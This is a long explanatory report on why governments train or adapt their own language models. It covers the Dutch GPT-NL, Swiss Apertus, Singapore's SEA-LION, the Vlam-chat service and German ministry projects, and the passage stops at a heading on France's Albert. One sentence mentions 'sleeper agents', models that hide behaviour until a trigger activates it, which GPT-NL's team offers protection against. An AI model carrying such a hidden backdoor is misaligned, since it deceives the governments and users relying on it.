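# Why governments train and run their own language models instead of relying on commercial chatbots

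## What it means for a government to run its own language model

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials in many countries have used chatbots to summarise reports, translate letters and draft replies. Most of these chatbots belong to American companies, which run them on their own computers. Several governments want an alternative that they control. Some pay for a new model centred on the national language. Others take a model that a company or university has published and install it on government machines. The Netherlands, Switzerland, France, Portugal, Singapore and South Korea have each tried at least one of these approaches. People use the phrase "a government's own language model" for both approaches and for some weaker arrangements. Part of the disagreement about these projects therefore comes from people talking about different things.

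### What a language model is

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of one. Given the start of a letter, it calculates which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the letter and repeats. With enough training, this ability lets it answer questions, summarise and draft text. Because each choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

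*Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (Van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes three stages that a model passes through. Governments get involved at different stages. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of raw text (web pages, forum posts, articles, scanned books) through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. This is by far the most expensive stage. The resulting model has a broad command of language but does not yet answer questions reliably. Fine-tuning teaches it to do so with far fewer and more carefully chosen examples, which are either instructions paired with a good response or human judgements about which responses are better.

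A developer can also train an existing model on more raw text, for instance in Khmer or Dutch. This is called continued pre-training, and it is a much smaller job than training a model from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION team added about 200 billion tokens to a model that the American company Meta had trained on more than 15 trillion, according to figures collected in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a decision guide for governments. The addition was little more than one per cent of the original.

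The last stage is inference, the everyday use of the finished model. The weights no longer change, so the model learns nothing from what an official types into it. A confidential memo can end up in a later model only if someone stores the text and uses it in a new round of training.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on a large enough machine. Van der Weide and colleagues estimate that a model with fewer than 13 billion weights will run on an ordinary server, and that one with up to about 70 billion needs a server with graphics processors. Larger models need a data centre.

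### One request, two routes

Staff at the Dutch health ministry broke government rules by using the free version of ChatGPT to draft answers to questions from members of parliament, Skipr reported in *VWS-medewerkers gebruikten gratis AI-tool voor Kamervragen* (2026).

When an official uses ChatGPT, they open a web page and paste in a question and some background. The text leaves the ministry's network and goes to a data centre that OpenAI owns or rents. Software there puts OpenAI's own standing instructions in front of the text, runs the model and sends the answer back to the browser. OpenAI decides which version of the model replies, what the standing instructions contain and how long it stores the conversation. Its terms and the user's settings determine whether the text may be used for training. An official with a free account has accepted those terms as a private consumer would, and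 the ministry has negotiated none of them.

SSC-ICT, an IT service organisation for several Dutch ministries, offers a program named Vlam-chat as a safe alternative to ChatGPT. Officials sign in with a government account, and their text goes to a cluster of graphics processors that SSC-ICT runs itself. In October 2025 the model on that cluster was Mistral Medium 3.1, made by the French company Mistral, according to SSC-ICT's *Overzicht vlam.ai* (2025).

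SSC-ICT does not train models or let its users retrain them, but it chooses which model runs and replaces it when it sees fit. It promises that the replacement will be at least as good for ordinary chat, but warns that anything else a department has built on the same connection may stop working. A department that relies on Vlam can therefore have its model changed by someone else, much as a customer of OpenAI can. Another part of the same state now makes that decision, which is a real difference, but a smaller one than the word "own" suggests.

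By November 2025, eight ministries, including the health ministry, had committed to Vlam-chat, with about 26,500 civil servants as its first users (Digital Government, *Government departments opt for secure SSC-ICT AI chatbot*, 2025). The following June, *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026) reported that the broad roll-out was still to come in the second half of the year. Skipr's report about the parliamentary questions appeared in November 2026, a year after the health ministry had signed up for Vlam-chat as the replacement.

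### Four ways to obtain a model

Lu and colleagues arrange a government's options on a range from buying a model to building one. Several of these researchers led the work on SEA-LION or on Apertus, the Swiss national model, so they know firsthand what building involves and also have some stake in that option.

A government has the least control when it pays to connect its software to a company's service. The software sends text to the company, and the government pays for each token. This is quick to set up and needs almost no hardware. The government controls what it sends, how it uses the answers and, through the contract, some of what the company may do with the text. It does not control the model itself, and the big providers replace or retire their versions within months to roughly a year.

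With a dedicated instance, a company reserves a copy of its model for one customer or licenses it for installation in government-approved computing facilities. Amazon's Bedrock service and the Canadian company Cohere sell such arrangements. The government gets a fixed version of the model and some control over where its text goes, but the model remains the company's product. Vlam is close to this, since it runs an already trained model on machines the state owns.

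The third way starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. A ministry or public institute adapts it by continuing its pre-training on national text, fine-tuning it for particular tasks, or further tuning what it refuses to write. The state then holds the adapted weights and decides where they run and when to replace them. It also inherits the original developer's choices. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data secret, so the ministry usually cannot check it.

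Training a model from scratch lets the state influence every stage, from the choice of texts to the values instilled by fine-tuning. It also requires data, computing power, electricity and scarce engineers on a scale that Lu and colleagues call potentially prohibitive. Even then, the state can still depend on foreign suppliers. Swiss developers built Apertus on a Swiss public supercomputer, which uses processors from Nvidia, an American company.

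Governments also combine these approaches. The most common combination is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model, which answers from them. The collection can stay in government hands while the model comes from a company. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, uses a variant to analyse 30,000 customer cases each quarter. Where the model runs still matters, because it has to read the passages. If they are sent to it over an ordinary paid connection, parts of the documents leave the government's systems. Another combination is the sovereign cloud, which is rented computing with promises about where the data, staff or legal control will stay. France and Germany announced one such partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP in November 2025, with European data centres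 and a supervisory board of European nationals.

### Who counts as the government

Ministries rarely train models themselves, so Lu and colleagues count three kinds of body as "the government": ministries and agencies; state-funded public institutes, such as AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION; and private firms that the state can make put national aims first through contracts or regulation. The Dutch project GPT-NL belongs to the second kind. TNO runs it with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN, which *Sovereign AI* (2025) gives as an example, is closer to the third.

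The wide definition makes sense because a state can control a model without employing the people who train it. But nobody has said how much influence the state needs. A firm that has taken public money could count as "the government" one year and not the next, for example if a foreign owner bought it. In this report, "national model" means a model trained or adapted with public money or under state direction for the country's own use, and the text notes where a private firm does the work.

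### Digital sovereignty, a disputed aim

Governments usually justify these projects by appeal to digital sovereignty, a state's ability to decide for itself how its data, software and computing are used. "Sovereignty" traditionally means independence from other states and supreme authority at home. *Digital sovereignty* (Pohle and Thiel, 2020) traces how the word moved into technology policy. In the 1990s many people expected the internet to weaken states. The power of a few large platform companies and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance reversed that argument. The paper calls the concept "highly contested" and treats it more as a way of arguing in politics than as a legal term. Some speakers want autonomy for the state, others for domestic companies or individual citizens, and these aims can conflict. For example, a rule that keeps data inside the country shields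 it from foreign intelligence services but may make it easier for the country's own services to reach.

In November 2025, the EU's member states agreed on the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, which defines digital sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions while still working with global partners where possible. It adds that this "does not mean isolation or protectionism". Austria, which had proposed the text, wrote of decisions "without undue reliance on external actors" in a note circulated by the Council of the EU (2025). Every member state signed, unsurprisingly, since "undue" leaves each of them free to decide how much reliance is too much. A government that buys from Microsoft on good terms and one that trains its own model could both claim to comply.

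*Sovereign AI* distinguishes control over data, computing, models and norms, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) places countries on a range between full domestic control and "managed interdependence" with foreign suppliers. Separating these kinds of control is more useful than treating them as one, because a ministry can have a lot of one and little of another. Vlam, for example, gives the Dutch state control of the data and the machines but very little say in how the model was developed.

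Others doubt governments' motives. In *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares national models to the dictionaries that new states once commissioned, and points out that governments usually intervene in language for their own ends. Serbia's head of e-government presented a national model as a tool of "state sovereignty". In 2022, Spain set aside €1 billion over five years for its languages, explicitly aiming to dominate AI services in Latin America, which is industrial policy more than self-protection. This does not show that the projects are useless, but it is a reason to ask whether officials' independence was ever the main purpose of each one.

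### What makes a model open, or European

The Dutch government prefers open-source or European models but lacked precise definitions of both terms. Digital Government's *Exploration of open and European language models in government* (2026) explains that the interior ministry therefore asked TNO to define them. The resulting study, published on 1 September 2026, treats openness as a scale with five levels.

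| Level | What the developer releases | What a government can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed source | Access to a service | Send requests | GPT-5, Claude Opus |
| Open code | Training code; weights under conditions | Train or run a model itself | Phi-4 |
| Open weights | Weights | Run and fine-tune | Llama 4, Mistral 7B |
| Open research | Weights and code, not all the data | Run, fine-tune, roughly reproduce | DeepSeek R1, EuroLLM |
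| Fully open source | Everything, training data included | Reproduce completely | OLMo, Apertus |

Closed and open-weight models are by far the most common. The scale of openness matters because companies choose their own labels, and some practise "open washing", which means they advertise the open parts of a model while withholding information that TNO's *Open and European language models* (2026) calls "essential for scientific scrutiny or legal assessment".

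Whether a model is European depends on three tests. First, an organisation based in Europe and subject to European law should make the model or steer its development. Second, the training data should comply with EU law, and the model should run on European machines or with a certified provider. The third test covers whether the developer trained the model on European languages and what values the developer's choices built into it.

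Few models clearly pass all three tests. Mistral's models pass on origin, but a ministry that uses them through Microsoft's Azure cloud is running them on an American platform. Meta's Llama fails on origin, but a ministry can run it entirely on its own servers. Apertus is about as open as a model can be, but the study's comparison table lists it as coming from outside the European Economic Area because Switzerland is not a member. GPT-NL does well on origin, infrastructure and accountability for its data, but its makers cannot publish the full training set because it contains copyrighted text. Van der Weide and colleagues use GPT-NL to argue that a European model that is not open can serve sovereignty better than a more open one from elsewhere. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but TNO is also one of GPT-NL's makers.

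Their scheme is too strict in treating a closed model as something a government can never host itself. Lu and colleagues describe private deployments, which exist for customers who want a company's model inside their own perimeter.

### From ChatGPT to the first national projects

Singapore was the first of the cases here to decide to build a model, in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release. It mainly wanted to learn how to train one, and was secondarily worried about sending sensitive text to public services. It released its first SEA-LION models, both small, in late 2023. In the Netherlands, TNO and its partners submitted their plan for GPT-NL in May 2023 and received €13.5 million in late November, according to Barbereau and Dom's *GPT-NL*. Both work at TNO, and they present the project as a direct response to ChatGPT's dominance. In 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and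 EPFL and the national supercomputing centre announced their open model, and OpenEuroLLM, a joint European effort by universities and companies, began work, according to the chronology in *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026). GPT-NL reached its first five pilot organisations in late February 2026, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. The 27 months between the grant and the pilots were long enough for commercial providers to have replaced their models several times.

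Some people think a country should train a national model, because only those who choose the data and the methods can answer for the result. Others would adapt open models and run them on government servers, as SEA-LION's makers later did and as the French state did for its assistant Albert. They think holding the weights gives a government most of the control for a fraction of the effort. A third group would buy from commercial providers under a good contract, since these companies have the strongest models and the staff to maintain them. A government can do all three at once. The Dutch state pays for GPT-NL and hosts a Mistral model for its ministries, but as far as TNO could establish, it still mostly uses American generative AI.

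## The case for training a national model from scratch

Training from scratch is the slowest and most expensive way to obtain a model, but Lokke Moerel, a professor of global ICT law at Tilburg University, thinks a country should do it. European governments and companies rely largely on cloud platforms, office software and AI tools from outside Europe, and Europe has responded mainly with regulation. In an interview in TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), a progress report on the Dutch national model, Moerel argues that those who only regulate other people's technology remain dependent on it. They "will always be chasing events", in Computer Weekly's translation, and have "no negotiating position".

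A ministry with a working model of its own can refuse a supplier's price and terms, which it would have to accept if it had no alternative. Moerel proposes that governments pay for European infrastructure and continue buying from foreign suppliers, but organise those purchases so that no single supplier can bring everything down.

But threatening to switch to a national model gives a ministry little bargaining power with Microsoft if officials would not choose that model for everyday work. Moerel also has a stake in the project, since she advised on its legal design and is a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster.

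Lensink (2024), GPT-NL's product manager, told a symposium that many existing models had learned from little or no Dutch text, did not sufficiently guarantee European values on bias, inclusion and explainability, and raised privacy and intellectual property problems. By March 2026 the team was also offering customers, in its slides, protection against "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger activates behaviour their maker hid in them. A state that trains its own model does not inherit behaviour hidden by another developer.

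### Data the state can account for

The legal argument began with a Dutch government position from the early days of ChatGPT. As Barbereau and Dom described it in 2024, public bodies could not use American or Chinese systems because nobody could guarantee that the providers complied with Dutch and European law. A model trained from scratch, with a legal check at every step, would let them use the technology lawfully. In practice, this position did not stop the Dutch state from going on to use mostly American generative AI.

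A second argument, which has held up better, is that anyone who adapts an existing model inherits the problems in its training data. If the original developer scraped books without permission or collected people's medical histories, that material has already shaped the weights, and further training does not reliably remove it. TNO gives this reason on its project page for training GPT-NL from scratch. It wants the model to inherit no text of unclear origin, copyright risk or personal data from another model.

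The Dutch national library, the KB, joined GPT-NL as a launching partner for a related reason. Its chief information officer, Niek Schroten, objects that well-known commercial tools used copyrighted work without authorisation, and he wants rights holders to be fairly compensated, according to *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026), a notice from CENL, the association of Europe's national libraries.

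A contract can stop a company from training on a ministry's letters, and a government server can keep the letters in the building, but neither changes what the model was already trained on. It is less clear how much this should worry a ministry. If the training data included work taken without permission, the writers have a grievance against the developer, but an official who asks the model to summarise a zoning plan has not obviously wronged them. The argument is therefore stronger as public ethics (a state should not build its services on work taken without permission) than as a warning about the ministry's own legal risk.

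### Building GPT-NL

In TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023), the three non-profit founders of GPT-NL promised transparent and verifiable AI that respects the ownership of data. TNO contributed experience with privacy and anonymisation, and SURF contributed its university contacts and access to Snellius, the national supercomputer. The Netherlands Forensic Institute had a use for the model, since its investigators have to search terabytes of seized evidence. The economic affairs ministry's €13.5 million supports a team of about 25 people across several organisations. Early on, people often told the team that the job was impossible on that budget.

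The GPT-NL team spent much of its effort choosing and cleaning text. It removed e-mail addresses and telephone numbers, which are of almost no use in training, and wrote separate filters to decide what it could keep about public figures. Some filters were too strict and removed good material. The team told Privacy First, the organisation behind the Dutch Privacy Awards, that it had published a data protection impact assessment of the whole system. It also said that the Dutch privacy regulator used GPT-NL as an example in discussions and that the French regulator adapted its guidance to the project's experience. The regulators' interest is a good sign, but it doesn't mean they have approved the model.

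*System Architecture Document* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), TNO's technical account of the training, describes a quality label for each collection of training text. Council papers from about 350 municipalities, provinces and water boards rank high, as do newspapers and texts from the Frisian Academy. Web pages under permissive licences rank in the middle. YouTube transcripts rank low, and so do the digitised records of the Dutch East India Company, which contain many scanning errors.

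The GPT-NL team rated part of its training text as low quality. It also used openly licensed web pages under their general licence and works whose copyright had expired, neither of which required asking permission. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) nevertheless presents the text as exclusively high-quality data for which owners gave explicit permission.

#### The deal with the publishers

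The GPT-NL team asked newspapers for permission to use their articles and agreed to pay. In July 2025 the members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the Dutch association of commercial news publishers, opened their archives to the project. Selmar Smit, one of GPT-NL's founders, called the agreement "the biggest milestone so far" in an interview with Vels (2025), in *Founder GPT-NL*. Silicon Canals reported that it covered more than 30 national and regional titles, that the news agency ANP had also joined, and that the partners expected the amount of high-quality Dutch text to double. The newspapers and other late additions increased it from about 15 billion tokens to 46 billion. The project claims to be the first to have reached paid agreements with all the major publishers in one market.

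Publishers had reason to hesitate because AI companies had already scraped their articles and used them to produce almost free news summaries that compete with the originals. The team therefore added technical measures that make it harder to extract licensed articles from the model. Data suppliers also receive part of the revenue and can join a Content Board that has a say in the model's future.

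The withdrawal clause was the hardest to write. The team first planned to let any supplier leave at any time, then realized it could not retrain the model and replace every customer's copy each time one left. Now, when a supplier withdraws, the team either takes measures to keep its content out of the model's answers or keeps paying the supplier until a new version comes out. The team wanted to avoid what it calls "Hotel California", after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave. The arrangement only partly avoids this, because the text stays in the model's weights until the next full training run, which nobody has yet promised to fund.

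#### Size, training and repetition

The team chose a model with 26 billion weights because it judged models of around 7 billion too weak for its intended work and models of 70 billion or more too large for its equipment. A common rule of thumb for using computing time efficiently gave a size of about 40 billion, but a smaller model costs less to run.

The project started from scratch on the training text and the weights, but it borrowed the architecture. The technical account says the architecture is based on Meta's Llama 3 in one place and on Google's Gemma 3 in another. The training software came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and the 88 H100 processors came from Nvidia. This reliance on American suppliers limits what the project can show about independence, though it does not undermine the argument from lawful data.

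Pre-training ran on Snellius from mid-June to December 2025, with interruptions because the supercomputer also serves other researchers. Staff took turns monitoring the run through the summer. The model trained on the collection three times, then went through a shorter final phase meant to favour the better sources, for a total of about 1.9 trillion tokens.

Adding up the figures that de Oliveira Filho and colleagues give for each phase shows how much of that was Dutch.

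| Text | Available, billions of tokens | Read in training, with repeats | Share of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 208 | 1,084 | 55% |
| Dutch | 61 | 447 | 23% |
| Program code | 232 | 277 | 14% |
| Other languages | 48 | 172 | 9% |

In 2024, Lensink planned to train the Dutch national model on equal parts Dutch and English. There was not enough lawful Dutch text, so the team repeated what it had, on average about seven times. The model was still trained on more than twice as much English as Dutch.

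#### From raw model to beta

When GPT-NL was asked straight after pre-training when *The Godfather* came out, it wrote 1972, then 1974, 1976 and so on up to 1992. To teach it to answer, the team commissioned Dutch examples in which one person wrote an instruction and another wrote the response. By March 2026 the team had about 10,000 of a planned 15,000, a set it called "quite small". The writers found some tasks hard, and their simplified texts were not good enough. These examples made up roughly 3 million of the 170 million or so tokens in the fine-tuning set. The rest came from public collections, including large English ones on science and mathematics. Many developers save work by using examples written by other AI models, but the team left these out for legal reasons.

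The interior ministry funded three of the first five trials of the GPT-NL beta, which began in February 2026, and TNO and the Forensic Institute ran the other two. Every early customer was therefore a founder or the government. The library followed in June with a study of whether the model could help people search its old newspapers and books.

TNO planned a wider roll-out for the second half of 2026, and in June CENL expected the public version at the end of the year. As of 25 November, TNO's project page had no announcement of a release. Its most recent news about the model, from 10 November, was about a trial in the newsroom of the publisher DPG Media.

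### Whose language, whose values

Supporters expect a national model to understand the country better than a foreign one. In 2024 Barbereau and Dom argued that ChatGPT and Gemini work in Dutch largely by translation and so miss its subtleties and cultural references. In *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?*, Ledoux-Beaugrand (2026) wrote that commercial chatbots have a good command of Dutch but do not always grasp the cultural context. This leaves a narrower argument that is harder to test. The argument is stronger for languages with less text online, such as Burmese, Lao and Khmer, which Lu and colleagues say many global models cover poorly.

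GPT-NL has some features that a foreign developer would have had little reason to add. The team built a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because existing ones tend to split Dutch words into many tokens. Using fewer tokens per word makes the model cheaper to run and lets it take in longer texts. Its Dutch sources also include material that a general web crawl may well miss, such as decades of regional news and the minutes of water boards.

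The GPT-NL project has done less to advance public values than its own statements suggest. After training a model to follow instructions, developers usually adjust its tone and how it handles harmful requests, then improve skills with checkable results, such as mathematics. In 2025 the GPT-NL team had time and data only for the instruction training, and it dropped safety goals from its priorities because it had no suitable data for them. So far, Dutch public values have influenced what GPT-NL was trained on and who was paid for that data much more than how the model answers.

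### Apertus and a different idea of lawful data

Switzerland's national supercomputing centre was already installing Alps, a system with more than 10,000 Nvidia processors suited to training AI, when ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 to use it. Researchers who would otherwise have had to ask companies for computing time could now train a large model on a public machine.

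Apertus came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. According to their technical report, its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, almost eight times as many as for GPT-NL, and used up to 4,096 processors at a time.

Apertus's developers found that much text by defining lawful data differently. European copyright law lets developers mine publicly accessible text unless the owner has reserved the right to it, and Apertus's data rules work the same way. The developers used only openly available text and respected the robots.txt files that websites use to restrict crawlers. If a site had since barred AI crawlers, they also removed its pages from older collections. They filtered out personal data and toxic text. To make the model less likely to repeat long passages word for word, they used a training method that skips a small share of tokens when measuring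 the model's errors.

Under the Swiss rules, developers may use a newspaper's public pages without paying unless the newspaper objects, whereas under the Dutch licence the newspaper agrees in advance and gets paid. Both approaches are more careful than scraping everything, and a government could defend either as lawful. The Swiss approach yields far more text, but the Dutch one fits better with Schroten's view that creators deserve compensation.

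Paying for training data also limits openness. Apertus's developers published the weights, the code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for preparing the data, under a licence that lets anyone use the model without asking permission. Outside researchers can therefore check claims about the training data. GPT-NL's makers cannot republish the newspapers they licensed, so they planned to release the free part of their collection and a description of the rest.

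Lu and colleagues list arguments for and against openness. Open models gain outside testing and public trust, but a country that publishes its training data gives up any advantage the data gave it. That loss seems small if the country wants a trustworthy tool for officials, but larger if it wants to build a domestic industry.

Apertus is also less national than its reputation suggests. Its training text covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40 per cent of it is not in English. The model's Swiss character comes more from its rules than from its languages. The developers wrote a charter of Swiss values and used it to tune the model's answers to contested questions, a kind of step that GPT-NL's team had to postpone.

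OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B with its weights, training code, logs and a large part of its training data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (4 December 2026).

### Objections to GPT-NL, and the replies

#### A short context

GPT-NL can process 4,096 tokens at once, about 3,000 words, including the instruction, the documents and the answer. Many policy papers are longer. This is a problem because the team designed the model to summarise and simplify supplied documents and answer questions from them.

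The team tried to extend the context limit and tested the result by hiding facts in long, irrelevant text and asking the model to find or combine them. GPT-NL's average score fell from 0.80 at 4,096 tokens to 0.70 at 16,384, while Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 0.95 to 0.92. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues call the long-context performance "very inferior" to that of leading models, and even to smaller ones a couple of years old, and add that GPT-NL also does badly at its original length. These tests used weights from before the third pass, so the finished model may do somewhat better.

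In response, TNO promised better document search in the short term and is exploring a more powerful successor with more languages and functions. Document search helps when an official needs a few paragraphs from a fifty-page document, because the software can select them and the model doesn't have to process the rest. It helps less when the official wants a summary of the whole document.

#### Comparisons with weak models

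In February 2026, Lensink reported that GPT-NL summarised better than older models "such as ChatGPT-3". OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The March slides compared GPT-NL with a newer model, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and presented GPT-NL's better summaries as proof that good data produces good results.

The team's technical evaluation does not support that lesson very well. It compared an earlier version of GPT-NL with OLMo 2, both before fine-tuning, and OLMo 2 did better at every kind of task. The team attributed the gap to OLMo 2 being trained on about six times as much text. Both results can be true, because fine-tuning may have closed the gap on summaries. However, neither of the models GPT-NL was compared with is what an official would otherwise use.

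Lensink answers that GPT-NL does not have to match the world's best models straight away, as long as it adds value in practice, and that only real users can show whether it does. The pilots are a fairer test than the slides, since in two of the ministry's three trials the team compares GPT-NL with the model the service uses now.

#### Weights on request

TNO announced GPT-NL in 2023 as an "open" language model. Its source code is open, but anyone who wants the weights has to request them and pay a price that, under the subsidy conditions, must cover running costs. TNO says it needs to know who has the model so that it can tell them about changes, for example after a data supplier withdraws. The deal with publishers also depends on this, because TNO cannot share revenue from copies it does not know about, and an article removed from version two remains in untracked copies of version one.

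This matters little to a ministry, which would get the file and run it on its own machines. Researchers lose more, because they cannot freely test claims about the model, and so does any small municipality that would have tried it out of curiosity. TNO expected to open access for research only with the wider roll-out. It also says its structure addresses the worry that an American company might one day buy the model, because GPT-NL belongs to public organisations. Lensink insists that TNO "will never become American".

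#### "Copilot, unless"

TNO warns the Netherlands about dependence on American technology, but its own staff use Microsoft's Copilot by default. Its policy is "Copilot, tenzij", or "Copilot, unless". The exception covers classified documents, privacy-sensitive data and other work with strict security requirements, for which TNO is testing GPT-NL on its own servers.

The policy makes more sense in light of the project's stated aims. The team told Privacy First that it does not mean GPT-NL to compete with the largest international models, and that its strength lies in specialised work for organisations that want control over their data, processes and infrastructure. On this view, a state needs its own model for the small share of its work that it must not send elsewhere, and can buy commercial services for the rest. Moerel's two tracks also allow for this.

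If most of TNO's staff work in Copilot all day, that weakens the case for training from scratch. Microsoft has little reason to fear losing the account, so the argument about bargaining power applies only to work done outside Copilot. The confidentiality of that work depends mainly on where the model runs, and TNO could install a stronger downloaded model on the same servers. GPT-NL's remaining advantage would be that its makers know where its text came from, and TNO has to persuade its own departments that this is worth the weaker answers.

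## The case for adapting open models on government servers

TNO could download a stronger model without training it, because companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral have already paid for the pre-training and published the weights. A ministry that copies the weights to machines it controls can keep its officials' text on those machines. No supplier can retire the ministry's copy, and the ministry can replace it when a better model comes out.

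Lu and colleagues argue that governments short of money or expertise will often find it more practical to start from an existing open model and work on the later stages of training, since full pre-training is "extremely costly and talent-intensive". Training Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, from scratch took about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), while adapting a Llama model of the same size to Southeast Asian languages took about 76,000.

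In return, the state accepts that someone else controlled pretraining, the most expensive stage of building the model. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the state wants to use the model for, so an ordinary task is a useful first example.

### Answering a letter from confidential files

A caseworker at a benefits agency might have to answer a man's written objection to a cut in his disability payment, using a file that holds a medical report, two earlier decisions and the notes of a telephone call. None of this material is allowed to leave the agency.

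The agency's IT staff have downloaded an open-weight model and put it on a server in their own data centre. Their software has split every document in the archive into short passages and converted each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. When the caseworker pastes in the man's letter, the software converts it the same way and looks for the closest matches among the files this caseworker may open. It finds the paragraph on how far the man can walk, the reasons for last year's decision and the relevant article of the regulation. It then sends the model these passages and the letter, with an instruction to draft a reply from the passages alone and mark which one supports each statement. The caseworker checks the one-page draft against the file, corrects it and signs.

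In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers using passages retrieved from the agency's archive. Much office work needs no other adaptation. The model's weights don't change, so the agency can switch to another model without altering the archive. If a regulation changes, staff replace one document and the next day's drafts use the new text.

If the drafts are accurate but chatty, or ignore the agency's fixed layout, the agency can fine-tune the model on a few thousand old letters paired with the replies that supervisors approved. A technique called LoRA takes little computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers that work alongside them. Fine-tuning suits style and format better than facts, because facts in the weights go out of date and the model may repeat them to a colleague who has no right to see the file. Lu and colleagues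 also warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct sensitive training data from a model's answers. A careful agency would therefore strip names and case details from the letters before training and leave the facts in the archive, where it can control who reads them.

Continued pre-training makes sense only if the model handles the language or the subject badly. A single agency doesn't have enough text for it. The SEA-LION team used 200 billion tokens, more than three times all the Dutch text that GPT-NL's team could lawfully collect. A national institute can do the training once and give the resulting model to every agency.

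The search is a weak point in such a system. If it returns the wrong paragraph, the model will work from it, and the draft will read just as well. New York City spent more than $600,000 developing its own legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. Lu and colleagues, who describe the case, conclude that a government without enough data and skill may be safer combining a reliable commercial model with controlled search.

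SkillsFuture Singapore already searches its customer cases this way, keeping both the documents and the model inside a controlled environment. Lu and colleagues say it processes data 62.5 times faster, but they don't name the baseline. French customs has a similar tool, built with Mistral and the French cloud company Outscale, that lets staff ask questions in plain language about the new, much denser customs code, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les douanes lancent un assistant IA avec Mistral et Outscale*.

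### Why SEA-LION's team stopped training from scratch

The team at AI Singapore has tried both approaches and explained why it changed course each time, so its experience is useful for comparing them. It trained SEA-LION v1 from scratch in two small sizes, with 3 and 7 billion weights. It did this partly to learn how, and partly because the licence for Meta's first LLaMA model ruled out commercial use and the team wanted companies as well as public bodies to use what it made.

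By the time of v2, other developers had released open models under more generous licences. Commercial models had also grown so large, and were trained on so much text, that a government team restricted to legally usable data could not match them. But the new open models had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao. The team therefore took an open model with 8 billion weights and continued its pre-training on regional text. In v3 it did the same with a model of 70 billion weights, then fine-tuned it on 12.3 million English examples and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages.

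Adapting an open model still took a lot of work. Material on rural farming and the lives of migrant workers was not online, so the team collected it through field interviews. AI could write examples quickly, but people had to check them by hand. Text owners expected higher prices because of well-known copyright lawsuits. There were no good tests for Lao or Khmer, so the team built its own.

For v4, the team reduced the model from 70 billion weights to 27 billion. Users in the region had said they preferred smaller models because large ones cost too much to install and run. The team had also concluded that it did not need to compete with the largest models, since other developers kept releasing better open models.

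Partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped build the data and train the models. Because they had the weights, they were then able to develop local variants, which a buyer of a commercial service could not have done.

SEA-LION's history supports adaptation, but the team learned how to train models by building v1 and might have adapted Llama less well without having done so. A ministry that begins with adaptation does not have that experience. Lu and colleagues use the term "capability debt" for what builds up when a country puts off such learning.

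### What German ministries build in-house

German federal ministries have taken this approach in many small projects. ÖFIT, a think tank at the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, studied these projects and favoured what it calls in-house development. This means building the application (the user interface, document search and connection to office software) around a model trained by someone else.

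For *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues selected projects from a government register of 182 uses of AI. In February 2025 they wrote to the 85 that seemed to involve language models. Sixty replied, and 33 of those used a language model and completed the questionnaire.

Seventeen of the 33 ran the model on their own machines, and only five used a public cloud. Eleven used a version of Llama, seven used Mistral, five used a model from OpenAI and three used DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Wachsmann and colleagues conclude that for many typical tasks the federal administration does not need the products of large, mostly non-European companies.

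Projects also divided 100 points among their reasons for choosing a model. On average, performance received about 20 and cost about 12. The freedom to change models, the ability to shape them and geopolitics all scored lower. German officials seem to have gained a good deal of control mainly because the open models were good and cheap. This suggests that the approach could spread without a political push, but also that a better or cheaper commercial offer could reverse the trend.

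Only 11 projects in the survey could switch between different developers' models within their application, although being able to change models is one of the main attractions of this approach. Wachsmann and colleagues say that the large systems shared between ministries do better, and that their operators could replace a model with low to moderate effort.

At the time of the survey, none of the systems could handle documents marked VS-NfD, Germany's lowest level of classification, although at least two teams said they were close. The systems only supported staff, so a failure would not have stopped a ministry from functioning. All the answers are self-assessments. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Digital sovereignty and large language models in federal administration* mentions that the interior ministry funds ÖFIT, so the think tank was assessing the federal administration that funds it.

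In interviews, project staff complained more about their archives than about the models. They had scans, videos and construction drawings in different formats and no common system for managing documents. They also wanted shared hardware, so that each ministry would not have to buy graphics processors that sit idle part of the time and soon go out of date. ÖFIT recommended pooling the machines. *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann 2026) then examined which existing systems other public bodies could reuse. The federal and state governments' IT planning council published this preliminary study in February 2026.

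### One platform for many ministries

#### France's Albert

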